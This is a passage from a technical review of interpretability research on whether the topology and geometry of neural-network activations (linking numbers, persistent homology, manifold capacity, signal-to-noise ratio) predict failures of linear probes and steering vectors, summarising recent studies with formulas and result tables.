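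*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the rapid fall on smaller versions of the datasets, but a different calculation showed that the actual topology changed much more gradually. The early layers can make separate pieces look merged. This can happen whenever the count uses a fixed distance scale, because a layer that squeezes two pieces close together lowers the count without joining them.

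The four cases show that a linear readout doesn't require Betti numbers to fall, although a fall can accompany successful classification. The disc and ring become linearly separable while keeping their topology. Their positions relative to each other change, which the Betti numbers of a single class don't measure.

### Linked classes

*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) uses the linking number, a topological quantity that does depend on the relative position of two classes. The linking number of two closed curves in three dimensions counts how many times one winds through the other. One can calculate it by drawing both curves on paper, giving each crossing between them a value of +1 or −1 according to its direction, and halving the total. Two interlocking rings have a linking number of 1 or −1.

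If a hyperplane separates two closed curves, their linking number is zero. Each curve can shrink to a point without leaving its own side, so the curves never touch while they shrink. The linking number can change only when the curves cross, and it is zero for two separate points. A linear probe will therefore misclassify some points if the linking number is nonzero. Curves with a linking number of zero may still not be linearly separable, because their convex hulls can overlap.

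Ren and Lim then ask which networks can pull linked classes apart. They consider networks that never use more than d dimensions at any layer and whose activation function is monotonic, meaning that it never changes direction between rising and falling. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is monotonic. They prove that no such network can make linked classes in d dimensions linearly separable, however many layers it has. The proof follows the linking number through the network:

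1. If a layer sends a point from each class to the same place, no later layer can tell those points apart. A successful network must therefore keep the classes disjoint at every layer.
2. Multiplying by an invertible matrix and adding an offset can reverse the sign of the linking number, but cannot make it zero.
3. For an increasing activation function σ, slide every point in a straight line from x to σ(x). If one point has a smaller i-th coordinate than another, it keeps the smaller one throughout the slide, although the two may become equal at the end. The classes do not collide on the way, and step 1 rules out a collision at the end, so the linking number stays the same. A decreasing function only adds a change of sign.
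4. A matrix that isn't invertible flattens some direction v. Suppose the flattened classes did not collide. Then one class could slide along v without ever touching the other, because sliding along v leaves its flattened image unchanged. Once the classes were far apart, their linking number would be zero, which contradicts the assumption that they are linked. Flattening therefore forces a collision.

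The linking number of the two curves is still nonzero at the last layer, so a linear probe cannot separate them there, because linearly separable curves have linking number zero. The disc inside a ring is the planar version of this theorem, with a point in place of one of the curves.

A network can escape the restriction by folding the space, for example by replacing a coordinate x with |x|. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, makes folding possible even with ReLU:

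|x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x)

Ren and Lim trained networks of width 3 on 6,000 points from two thickened, interlocking rings, with 30 runs for each depth. Plain ReLU networks never exceeded 92.8% accuracy. The best runs reached 100% for networks with GELU, an activation function that dips before it rises, at depths of 5 to 12 layers, and for ReLU networks with skip connections at every depth from 3 to 8. The theorem rules out perfect accuracy for the plain ReLU networks but does not predict how far accuracy falls short, which depends on how much of each class lies close to where they interlock.

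This result does not limit language models, since transformers have skip connections and attention, and both can fold the space. Their width is an even stronger reason. Two closed shapes of dimensions m and n have a linking number only when

m + n + 1 = d

Two loops can link in three dimensions but not in four, where one can slip past the other through the extra dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, the dimensions of two linked regions would have to add up to 4,095, but estimates of intrinsic dimension for language-model activations are often around ten.

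Ren and Lim also show that a ReLU network with one extra dimension can separate any disjoint classes that are closed and bounded. In an experiment with linked spheres in seven dimensions, increasing the layer width from 7 to 35 raised average accuracy from 87.9% to 99.6%.

Extra dimensions help only if the activations vary along them. Two interlocking rings can be pulled apart in four dimensions, but while every point has a fourth coordinate of zero, their convex hulls still overlap and a linear probe still fails. The network has to bend one ring into the fourth dimension before a linear probe can separate them, just as x² + y² lifted the ring above the disc.

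### Linking and errors on real images

Ren and Lim looked for linked classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They projected the pixels onto three principal components, connected each image to near neighbours from its own class, and searched the graphs for linked loops. They repeated this 11 times with newly altered copies of the images. Of the 45 pairs of classes, 27 were linked in more than 70% of the runs.

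Networks also tended to confuse the pairs that were linked more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.48 across 42 trained networks. In ReLU networks, confusion rates were 6.4% for consistently linked pairs and 2.1% for rarely linked pairs. Simpler statistics correlated with confusion almost as well, at 0.41 for the average distance between images in the two classes and 0.36 for the minimum distance. With only 45 pairs built from ten classes, the difference between 0.48 and 0.41 is weak evidence that linking adds information.

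A comparison of activation functions tests the theory more directly. On deer against dogs, a pair linked in 91% of runs, the best non-monotonic network beat the best monotonic one by 1.2 percentage points. On frogs against ships, linked in 18% of runs, the difference was only 0.1 points, but accuracy was already close to 98%, so there was little room for a difference. Skip connections removed the non-monotonic networks' advantage, as the theory predicts.

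The main weakness is the projection to three dimensions. Ren and Lim found links in 21 of the 45 pairs when they projected onto principal components, but in 31 to 43 pairs when they used random projections with the same procedure. Two clouds that overlap after projection will often contain linked loops, so the measure may largely reflect overlap. They also describe the evidence as correlational and note that similar-looking animals are both harder to classify and more often linked.

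This is the closest existing test of whether topology predicts classification error, but it uses linking numbers and the errors of whole networks. No published study appears to have correlated the persistent homology of a concept region with the error of a linear probe for that concept.

### Why perfect training accuracy shows little

The convex-hull condition applies to both a finite sample and the region it comes from, but the results can differ. In high dimensions, the hulls of two small samples almost never meet, even if the regions overlap completely.

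Cover's counting theorem, from 1965, makes this precise. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. General position means that the points have no special alignments, such as three on a line. For seven days on a circle in the plane, the formula gives 2 · (1 + 6 + 15) = 44, the number in the weekday example.

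If N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every possible term and equals 2ᴺ, the total number of labellings. A hyperplane can therefore separate 2,000 examples in general position in 4,096 dimensions under any labelling. Counting equations also shows this. A probe that outputs a chosen +1 or −1 for each example must satisfy 2,000 equations, and it has 4,097 adjustable numbers (4,096 weights and an offset), so a solution exists.

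| Examples in 4,096 dimensions | Share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate |
|---|---|
| 4,097 or fewer | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,500 | 0.05% |

Real activations may not be in general position. Identical activations with opposite labels, for instance, make separation impossible. If all the activations lay in a flat subspace of 500 dimensions, the halfway point would fall from 8,194 examples to 1,002, and separating 2,000 examples perfectly would be strong evidence of structure. But small variations in the remaining directions are enough to restore general position, and a probe without regularisation can use them to separate the examples.

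A probe's accuracy is informative only on held-out data. Training the same probe on shuffled labels is a useful control. With 2,000 examples, the control probe can still reach 100% accuracy on the training data, but it should score about 50% on held-out data if the classes are balanced.

More detailed measures of separability have the same limitation. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, look for the hyperplane that keeps all of class A on one side with as few points of class B as possible. Their measure is 1 minus the ratio of those B points to the points in A. It depends on which class must stay together. For the disc inside a ring, with equally many points in each, the measure is 0 if the line must keep the whole ring on one side, because that side also contains the whole disc. If the line must keep the whole disc on one side,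 it can cut off a third of the ring, and the measure is ⅓. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix doesn't change the measure. But for 2,000 examples in general position in 4,096 dimensions, it always equals 1.

### Manifold capacity

Cover's theorem implies that a hyperplane can separate about half of the possible two-class labelings of points in general position when there are two points per dimension. Manifold capacity extends this calculation from single points to clouds of points, where every point in a cloud must receive the same label. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky developed the theory in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2018), and Cohen and colleagues applied it to the object classes of image-recognition networks in 2020.

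Researchers measure capacity by projecting P clouds onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. N is the smallest number of dimensions at which a hyperplane can still separate the clouds at least half the time. The capacity is P/N, so a high capacity means that the clouds remain separable in few dimensions.

Capacity falls as the clouds get wider or higher-dimensional. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky found that capacity drops from high to low around a radius proportional to 1/√D, where D is a cloud's dimension and the radius is relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Quadrupling the dimension therefore halves the radius at which capacity drops. The theory calculates radius and dimension from the points that constrain the hyperplane, called anchor points. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) compares them to support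 vectors, the few examples that determine a maximum-margin classifier. Variation that never affects the hyperplane's position therefore has little effect on the calculated radius and dimension.

A newer version of the theory gives a compact formula, which Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) use in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*:

N = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + 1/R²))

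R is the effective radius and D is the effective dimension. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the classes inefficiently. With 100 classes, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, the classes need about 556 dimensions. Doubling R raises this to 889, and doubling D instead raises it to 1,111.

Chou and colleagues tested whether such measurements predict how well a network's features work on new classes. They trained several kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 with many settings, and every network reached a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They froze each network and trained a linear probe on its activations for CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes. Probe accuracy varied widely, even between networks with almost equal accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lower effective dimension and lower utility, both measured on CIFAR-10 alone, were consistently associated with less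 accurate probes on the new classes.

In the formula, a lower dimension makes classes easier to separate, but this applies only to the classes whose dimension is measured. The researchers measured the training classes, while the probe had to separate new ones, so the opposite effect of dimension doesn't contradict the formula. Chou and colleagues suggest that if a network compresses its training classes too much, it keeps only the features needed for them. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) reports that capacity measured on the new classes does rise and fall with accuracy. A low dimension in the training classes can therefore be a good sign for a probe that separates those classes and a bad sign for one that separates new classes.

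Chou and colleagues also applied the measurements to publicly available networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Each architecture came with older and newer weights, and the newer ones always had higher ImageNet accuracy. Across 14 architectures and nine new datasets, the weights with higher effective dimension and utility had the better features in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). The weights with higher ImageNet accuracy had the better features in only 37% of comparisons.

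That baseline is easy to beat, because the newer weights usually transferred worse. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67%. The geometric rule chose the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, so its entire advantage over always choosing them comes from the remaining one, WideResNet. The rule was right in 81% of comparisons for the eight RegNets and 44% for the three vision transformers.

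The CIFAR experiments are stronger evidence because they cover many more networks, but the simpler participation ratio also predicted performance well in them. When the shift was blur or noise instead of new classes, ordinary test accuracy predicted performance best. Manifold capacity therefore predicts linear probe performance to some extent, but it measures size, dimension and position rather than topology.

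### Why probes fail in practice

Recent studies of real probes suggest that they can fail because the classes overlap or because datasets differ, which has little to do with holes or separate pieces.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, measured how much the scores of tokens inside and outside a concept overlap. They scored each token by the dot product of its activation with a concept vector, in models that process images and text. For the concept "joy", a few words in a joyful passage had very high scores, while many others scored no higher than words in passages without joy. On a dataset of surfaces and materials, they set a threshold that only 2% of tokens outside the concept exceeded. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of tokens inside the concept exceeded it.

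Part of the problem is that when a passage is labeled as expressing joy, the label applies to every word in it, including words that don't express joy. The concept region then includes activations that contain little information about the concept, and no boundary of any shape can separate those reliably. But overlap along one direction doesn't prove that the clouds overlap in the full space, so a nonlinear probe might still find a difference.

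Goldberg and colleagues offer an explanation for the few very high scores. Suppose an attention head both looks for a concept and writes it back into the activations. They prove that, without noise, each such layer multiplies the gap between two tokens' scores by

1 + λγV

where γ and λ measure how strongly the head reads and writes the concept, and V is an average variance of the scores, weighted by attention. When the scores are skewed towards high values, gaps between the highest scores grow fastest. After enough layers, attention concentrates on the extreme tokens and the relative differences shrink again.

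Detecting a concept from its highest-scoring tokens gave an F1 score of 0.83 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. On a dataset of emotions in text, the score was 0.45, compared with 0.35. Including tokens beyond the top 5 to 10% of scores within the concept made detection worse. The probe was still linear, and the improvement came from choosing which tokens to use.

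In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) tested linear probes on a different dataset from the one used to train them. They drew 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles, using the same set of coordinates to place people and animals in both. They trained linear probes to predict the positions from the activations of DINOv3, a vision transformer. The average correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 when the probes were trained and tested on the same style, and 0.65 when they were trained on one style and tested on the other.

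Correlation ignores errors of scale, so it understates the failure. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average, fell as low as −58.8 across styles. Rescaling the probe's output with examples from the new style raised R² to 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, so part of the problem was that activations in the two styles differed in scale. Betti numbers could not have revealed this part of the failure, because stretching a cloud uniformly doesn't change them.

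High probe accuracy can also be misleading about shape, because it is compatible with a strongly curved region in which the concept accounts for little of the variation in activations. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a large enough set of random nonlinear features lets a linear probe read almost any smooth property of the input. An untrained copy of DINOv3 already gave an R² of 0.66 for the positions, and training raised the score by a factor of only about 1.4. Predicting the activations from the positions separated the two networks far more clearly, with positions explaining 18% of the variance in the trained network's activations and 2% in the untrained one's.

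The most direct way to find out whether shape causes a linear probe to fail is to compare it with a nonlinear probe trained on the same activations. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is present but a flat boundary cannot separate the classes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) makes this comparison at each layer, using a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict the base forms and grammatical endings of words.

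| Linear probe, held-out data | Nonlinear probe, held-out data | Both on a new dataset | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | – | Shape of the regions |
| Fails | Fails | – | Overlap, poor labels or too little data |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fail | Shift between datasets |

The nonlinear probe needs enough data to learn a curved boundary, so shape may still be the problem if both probes fail. Even so, training a second probe on existing activations takes less work than interpreting a barcode, and it directly tests whether a curved boundary can separate the concept.

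### Topology of the relations between concepts

Persistent homology can also describe how concepts interfere with one another. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, score each concept by how much better a probe predicts it than a constant guess would. For each pair, they measure how much erasing one concept from the activations lowers the other's score. They lower a threshold from the highest score. A component appears when the threshold reaches a concept's score, and two components merge at a level that depends on the interference between them. If two concepts have scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and an interference of 0.5, they merge at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the weaker concept's bar runs from 0.6 to 0.3. Pont and Garth adjust the activations to lower these merging levels before erasing an unwanted concept. Across seven erasure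 methods and four datasets, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples by an average of 21.9 percentage points. On a dataset of birds with misleading backgrounds, the best result rose from 27.9% to 74.7%. The persistence diagram contains only components, and it summarises probe scores and interference rather than distances between activations, so two concept regions with very different shapes can produce the same diagram.

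## Do shape measurements predict when steering fails?

A direct test exists for steering vectors but not for probes. In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai took four measurements of the activations used to compute each steering vector and compared them with the vector's steerability on held-out questions. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets (26 on personality and values, seven on safety and five on truthfulness) and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

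### Four measurements on 38 datasets

- The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻). Here μ is the steering vector, and Tr Σ⁺ and Tr Σ⁻ are the total variances of the clouds with and without the concept.
- Mean alignment is the average cosine between the individual displacements and μ.
- Manifold capacity is high when the two clouds remain linearly separable in few dimensions.
- Intrinsic dimension is the TwoNN estimate for the displacement cloud. It describes how the concept's effect varies between prompts, so it is not the dimension of the concept region.

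Each observation is one dataset at one layer. The next table shows the range of correlations with steerability across the six models, then the correlation across all models after controlling for layer or dataset.

| Measurement | Pearson r | Rank correlation | r, controlling for layer | r, controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
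| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The differences between datasets that remain after controlling for layer matter most for predicting which concepts will fail. Intrinsic dimension is almost useless for this. Its correlation also changes sign between types of dataset. It is negative on the personality datasets (−0.29 to −0.07) but positive on the safety datasets (0.40 to 0.62) and the truthfulness datasets (0.19 to 0.55). The positive correlations come from only seven safety datasets and five truthfulness datasets.

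Bhattarai and Alhanai call SNR the best predictor, but mean alignment has a slightly higher rank correlation in all six models. Manifold capacity is also predictive, but less so than either measure. They do not report whether adding capacity or dimension improves a prediction that already uses SNR.

The 38 datasets and 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B give 1,216 combinations, but neighbouring layers have similar activations, so there are fewer independent observations than that. If each dataset counts as one observation, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.32 to be significant at the 5% level. Four of the six correlations for intrinsic dimension are below that, while all those for SNR are far above it.

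### Why the signal-to-noise ratio works

SNR and mean alignment are closely related. If the two activations in each pair vary independently around their means, a typical displacement has squared length ‖μ‖² + Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻, and the average cosine is about

√(SNR / (1 + SNR))

An SNR of 0.1 then corresponds to an alignment of 0.30. The relation is only approximate in practice, because the two prompts in a pair share most of their words, but it explains why the two measurements perform similarly.

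Part of the correlation may come from the length of the steering vector μ. One unit of steering strength adds all of μ, so a longer vector changes the activations more. On the personality datasets, ‖μ‖² alone had correlations of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability in the Qwen and Gemma models. In the two Llama models, its correlations were only −0.03 and 0.12, while those of the full ratio were 0.70 and 0.65. Dividing by the variance may help in the Llama models because it expresses the vector's length relative to the size of the activations. Scaling every vector to the same fraction of the activations' length would show how much of the correlation remains.

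Bhattarai and Alhanai propose instead that SNR is high when μ points along the concept's true direction, v₀. They tested this on their synthetic activations, with 20 to 120 features unrelated to v₀ active at a time. In 6,000 runs, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between μ and v₀. It was only weakly related to the number of active features (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the features' directions overlapped (−0.01).

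The way they built the data makes a high correlation almost inevitable. Let Δ be the true gap between the classes along v₀, T the total variance of the two clouds, and n the number of pairs. If the unrelated features vary independently and are nearly perpendicular to v₀, then

SNR ≈ Δ²/T + 1/n

cosine with v₀ ≈ 1 / √(1 + T/(nΔ²))

With n fixed at 400 pairs, both quantities rise with Δ²/T. The artificial concept always has one straight direction, and the vector can fail only if sampling noise makes the estimate inaccurate. The experiment therefore cannot show whether SNR detects curved or divided regions.

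Sampling noise is probably not the main reason real steering vectors fail. Braun found that for most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with one built from 500. The 150 pairs came from the same 500, which inflates the agreement, but many vectors that steer badly still appear to be fairly precise estimates of a mean that would itself steer badly.

### Agreement and separation at a single layer

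Braun had already tested two simple predictors in 2025 on 36 datasets at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. One, directional agreement, is the same as mean alignment. The other, d′, is the distance between the two clouds' means along the steering direction, divided by their spread. Datasets with higher values of either predictor had significantly higher steerability and fewer prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. The share of such prompts ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

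Braun also projected the activations onto directions found by linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression. Along these directions, even the datasets where steering worked badly separated almost completely. But the projected activations were the same 1,000 used to train each classifier. With so few activations in 4,096 dimensions, this separation does not show that a reliable probe exists for concepts that resist steering.

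Another of Braun's experiments comes closest to testing whether agreement causes good steering. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Adding an instruction or five worked examples made the displacements agree more closely, but no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the others, and every kind moved 29 to 43% of test prompts the wrong way. So although agreement predicts which datasets steer well, raising it within a dataset did not improve steering. This may be because an instruction adds the same change to every displacement, and that change may have little to do with the concept.

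### Choosing a layer by total H0 persistence

TopoSteer, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in November 2026, is the only method here that uses persistent homology to make a steering decision. It standardises the activations at each layer, forms the displacement cloud, and scores the layer by total H0 persistence, which is the length of the cloud's minimum spanning tree. It then adds the ordinary difference-of-means vectors at the highest-scoring layers. The main competitor, LayerNavigator, also needs no trial steering. It scores each layer by D + C, where D is the share of the variance along the steering direction that comes from the difference between the two classes, and C is mean alignment.

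Nguyen and colleagues prove that total H0 persistence and D can rank layers in opposite orders. Keep the mean displacement fixed and multiply every deviation from it by σ, without changing the standardisation. If L is the tree length when σ = 1, then

total H0 persistence = σL

D = B / (B + σ²W)

where B and W are the variances between and within classes along the steering direction when σ = 1. As σ rises, persistence increases and D decreases. In their two-dimensional example, raising σ from 0.6 to 2.4 increases the tree length from 4.8 to 19.2 and lowers D from 0.98 to 0.78.

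The theorem shows that the scores can disagree, but not which one identifies the better layer. The steering vector is the same for every σ, so the proof gives no reason to expect it to work better when the displacements are more dispersed.

The evidence for TopoSteer comes from six personality datasets and five models. Nguyen and colleagues steered one, two or three layers at once, which gives 15 combinations of model and number of layers. They tested two variants, and the gains they quote come from whichever did better. They report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in ten combinations, tied in one and lost in four, but this is the record of the unit-length variant, which scales every displacement to length 1 before building the tree. The main variant won seven, tied one and lost seven.

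The table gives the average probability of the target answer over the 15 combinations, and again without Qwen2.5-3B.

| Choice of layers | All five models | Without Qwen2.5-3B | Against LayerNavigator (won, tied, lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% | 78.1% | – |
| D alone | 77.1% | 81.6% | – |
| Random, from the middle third | 77.5% | 81.2% | – |
| LayerNavigator | 78.8% | 82.3% | – |
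| TopoSteer, main variant | 78.9% | 83.1% | 7, 1, 7 |
| TopoSteer, unit-length variant | 81.5% | 82.8% | 10, 1, 4 |

The main variant's average is almost the same as LayerNavigator's. Most of the unit-length variant's advantage comes from Qwen2.5-3B, where it gained 7 to 14 points. Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding layers one at a time and remeasuring after each one. With two or three layers, the main variant then beat LayerNavigator in four of ten combinations, and the unit-length variant beat it in six.

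A method that tests steering at different layers on labelled validation prompts averaged 81.3%, compared with 78.9% for the main variant. It took 15.9 minutes for all six tasks instead of 8.4, so avoiding trial steering saved only 7.5 minutes at this scale.

### Topology or spread

In high dimensions, the link between total H0 persistence and spread becomes a simple formula. Nguyen and colleagues derive it for N points on a sphere of radius R. As the dimension grows, all the distances approach √2·R, so the tree length approaches

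(N − 1)·√2·R

This formula contains no information about how the points connect. The tree for each dataset joins 700 displacements with 699 edges. If the cloud splits into two pieces, only one of those edges crosses the gap.

The unit-length variant removes differences in length and measures how widely the directions spread. If all the distances are nearly equal and C is the average cosine with the mean, its score is about

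(N − 1)·√(2(1 − C²))

For 700 displacements, raising C from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the score from about 943 to 791. The variant therefore tends to pick the layers with the least directional agreement, the opposite of what LayerNavigator's C term rewards. This formula is less accurate because of the answer-polarity axis, which splits the displacements by whether the target answer is "Yes" or "No".

It is odd that dispersion should help, since other studies found that agreement helps. Depth may explain this, because the displacement clouds grow towards the later layers and a tree length can therefore act as a proxy for layer number. On Qwen2.5-3B, with three layers to choose, the unit-length variant nearly always picked layers near the end of the network. For conscientiousness it picked the last three, layers 33 to 35, and the target answer's probability reached 84.9%. LayerNavigator picked layers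 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%. Always steering the last three layers would have given the same result for conscientiousness without any measurement, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this baseline.

Dispersion does not appear to help steering in general. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that higher alignment still went with higher steerability when they controlled for dataset by comparing layers within the same dataset. They measured a slope in logits, while the other study measured a probability at one strength, so the two results are not exact opposites.

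Tree length contains some information that total variance lacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulation, a cloud in two pieces had a tree 0.58 times as long as a single cloud with the same total variance, because most edges stay within a piece. The divided cloud therefore scored lower, which is appropriate because one mean vector fits neither piece. But when they kept the spread within each piece fixed and moved the pieces apart, the divided cloud wrongly scored slightly higher than the single one if the classes with and without the concept were also far enough apart. They recommend checking the longest edge's share of the tree, which was higher for the divided cloud in every case, but they do not report this check for the layers they steered.

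### Loops and voids as predictors

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the only test here that uses loops and voids. They ranked layers by the mean, maximum and total persistence in H0, H1 and H2, and by bar counts, entropies and various combinations. They did this for three kinds of point cloud, with up to seven distance measures, and steered one, two, three or five layers. For each of the 30 pairs of model and dataset, they picked the settings that performed best on the test questions. These matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 pairs, by 4.0 points on average, and half of the 30 winning settings used a loop statistic.

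These results are an upper bound, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose each winner after seeing its test score, and no single statistic won consistently. The mean, maximum and total persistence alone give 756 combinations when tried with every cloud, distance and number of layers. Among hundreds of arbitrary rankings, some would pick good layers by chance, so a fair baseline would be the best of equally many random rankings.

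Even a successful ranking of layers would not show that loops predict for which concepts steering fails. None of these studies tests whether the H1 or H2 bars of a concept's activations predict how steerable that concept is compared with others. Curvature has not been tested this way either. Raval and colleagues measured distortion for four concepts but did not use it to predict failures of linear steering.

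### Poor search as a rival explanation

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a concept may appear unsteerable because the experimenter chose the wrong layer or strength. Rank-1 steering uses a single vector. They steered 20 styles and traits, such as humour, hedging and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in three models with 2, 27 and 70 billion parameters. Another language model scored the free-form answers from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence. Utility is the average of the two scores, so a coherent answer with no trace of the concept scores about 50.

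Agreement between displacements is a useful guide to which layers to search, but it is not reliable for every concept. The best layer differed widely between concepts, so Robertson and colleagues gave an automatic search 50 attempts to find a good layer and strength for each one. The search took an average of 13.7 attempts to reach 95% of the best utility found. Restricting it to the 15 layers where the displacements agreed most cut this to 8.2 attempts and hardly changed the best utility on average. However, the restriction noticeably lowered the best utility for 8 of the 60 combinations of concept and model, by up to 10.8 points.

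Search does not explain all the differences. Robertson and colleagues built displacements from five pairs of contrasting prompts, each applied to 100 questions, and defined a concept's granularity as

granularity = γ / A

where A is the average cosine between all pairs of displacements and γ is the average for pairs that share a question. If γ is 0.6 and A is 0.5, the granularity is 1.2, which means that the concept's direction changes from question to question. Concepts with higher granularity had lower utility even after the search, with a correlation of −0.46. (The abstract calls this a Pearson correlation and the main text a rank correlation.) They also tended to remain below the utility that prompting alone achieved.

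A correlation of −0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in utility. The text reports it for 20 concepts on one model, but the p-value, below 0.001, fits a sample of all 60 combinations of concept and model. These combinations are not independent, because the same concepts tend to vary between questions in every model. The search used the same 100 questions to choose the layer and strength and to measure the best utility, so the best scores are somewhat too high.

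Granularity does not identify a particular shape, because a direction that changes between questions could come from a curved region, a region in several pieces or differences in wording. Granularity can also fall below 1 when the prompt's wording matters more than the question. This can happen because displacements that share a question always come from different prompt pairs, while some displacements from different questions share a prompt pair. On the 27-billion-parameter model, granularity ranged from 0.73 to 1.18.

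Robertson and colleagues use these measurements in a workflow called GRACE. It uses agreement between prompt pairs to narrow the search, clusters the pairs if they disagree, and averages unit-length displacements so a few long ones don't dominate. These fixes helped mainly with low-granularity concepts.

Poor search is a more serious concern for Braun's results, which all come from layer 13. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured every layer, and their correlation for SNR held after they controlled for layer. But they did not test whether SNR predicts how steerable each dataset is at its own best layer. That test would distinguish concepts that are hard to steer from concepts that need a different layer.

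### Alignment with the output matrix

Measurements of the activation cloud alone cannot determine whether steering will fail, because steering also depends on how the rest of the network uses the activations. For example, rotating all the activations preserves every distance and angle between them, so barcodes, intrinsic dimension, curvature, SNR and mean alignment stay the same. But if the later layers are left unchanged, the rotated steering vector may point in a direction that has no effect on them.

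*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) directly tests whether a measurement called the linear accessibility profile predicts steering success. The method applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an earlier layer's activation on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which the correct next word then gets the highest score. Steering here means raising the probability of a chosen word, using the difference in activations between prompts where that word is correct and prompts where another word is.

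Across 24 concepts with matched prompts and two possible answers each, a concept's highest accessibility at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with almost no accessibility and almost no steering effect. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in three Qwen and Llama models. In a separate comparison of layers for five broader task families, the correlation was 0.51 after controlling for layer.

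These correlations are higher than those for SNR, but the task is also easier to predict, because the measurement and the outcome both concern the probability of one next word and use the same output matrix. Accessibility can still fail to reflect obvious obstacles. For one gender concept, accessibility was 0.50 but steering had little effect, because the target word "she" already had a probability of about 0.4.

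Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct each activation before applying the output matrix. For geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, this raised accuracy from 28% to 100%, and Billa interprets such gaps as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the network may have learned just a linear map that turns the activations towards the output matrix, so a gap does not prove that the region is curved or disconnected. Billa's own comparison supports this explanation, since a learned linear correction, called a tuned lens, raised geography accuracy at layer 22 from 26% to 70%.

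A trained linear probe also exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. But if the probe had to distinguish prompts for the target word from all others, always answering "other" would score between 88% and 99% in the five families. The tuned lens is therefore the better evidence that much of the gap is linear.

### Comparing the studies

| Measurement | Cloud | Outcome | Controls or comparison | Result |
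|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR (Bhattarai and Alhanai) | With and without the concept | Steerability | Layer, dataset | r = 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Mean alignment (Bhattarai and Alhanai) | Displacements | Steerability | Layer, dataset | r = 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity (Bhattarai and Alhanai) | With and without the concept | Steerability | Layer, dataset | r = 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension (Bhattarai and Alhanai) | Displacements | Steerability | Layer, dataset | r = 0.16 to 0.39, or 0.07 controlling for layer |
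| Agreement and d′ (Braun) | Displacements; both classes | Steerability | One fixed layer | Significant rank correlations |
| Total H0 persistence (Nguyen and colleagues) | Standardised displacements | Probability of target answer | LayerNavigator, random layers | 7 wins, 1 tie, 7 losses |
| Granularity (Robertson and colleagues) | Displacements | Best utility found | Search over layer and strength | −0.46 |
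| Linear accessibility (Billa) | Activations read through the output matrix | Probability of target word | Matched concepts | ρ = 0.86 to 0.91 |

The results in the last column are not directly comparable, because the outcomes and models differ. SNR and alignment have the strongest support among the measurements that use only the activation cloud, because their results held in six models and under both controls. Neither depends on the number of holes or pieces.

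None of the correlations establishes whether the measured property causes steering to succeed. Except for Robertson and colleagues' judged answers, the outcomes in the table are probabilities or logits for short answers. A vector that raises these may still have little effect on longer text or make it less fluent. Most of the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest had 70 billion.

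### Probes and steering vectors can fail separately

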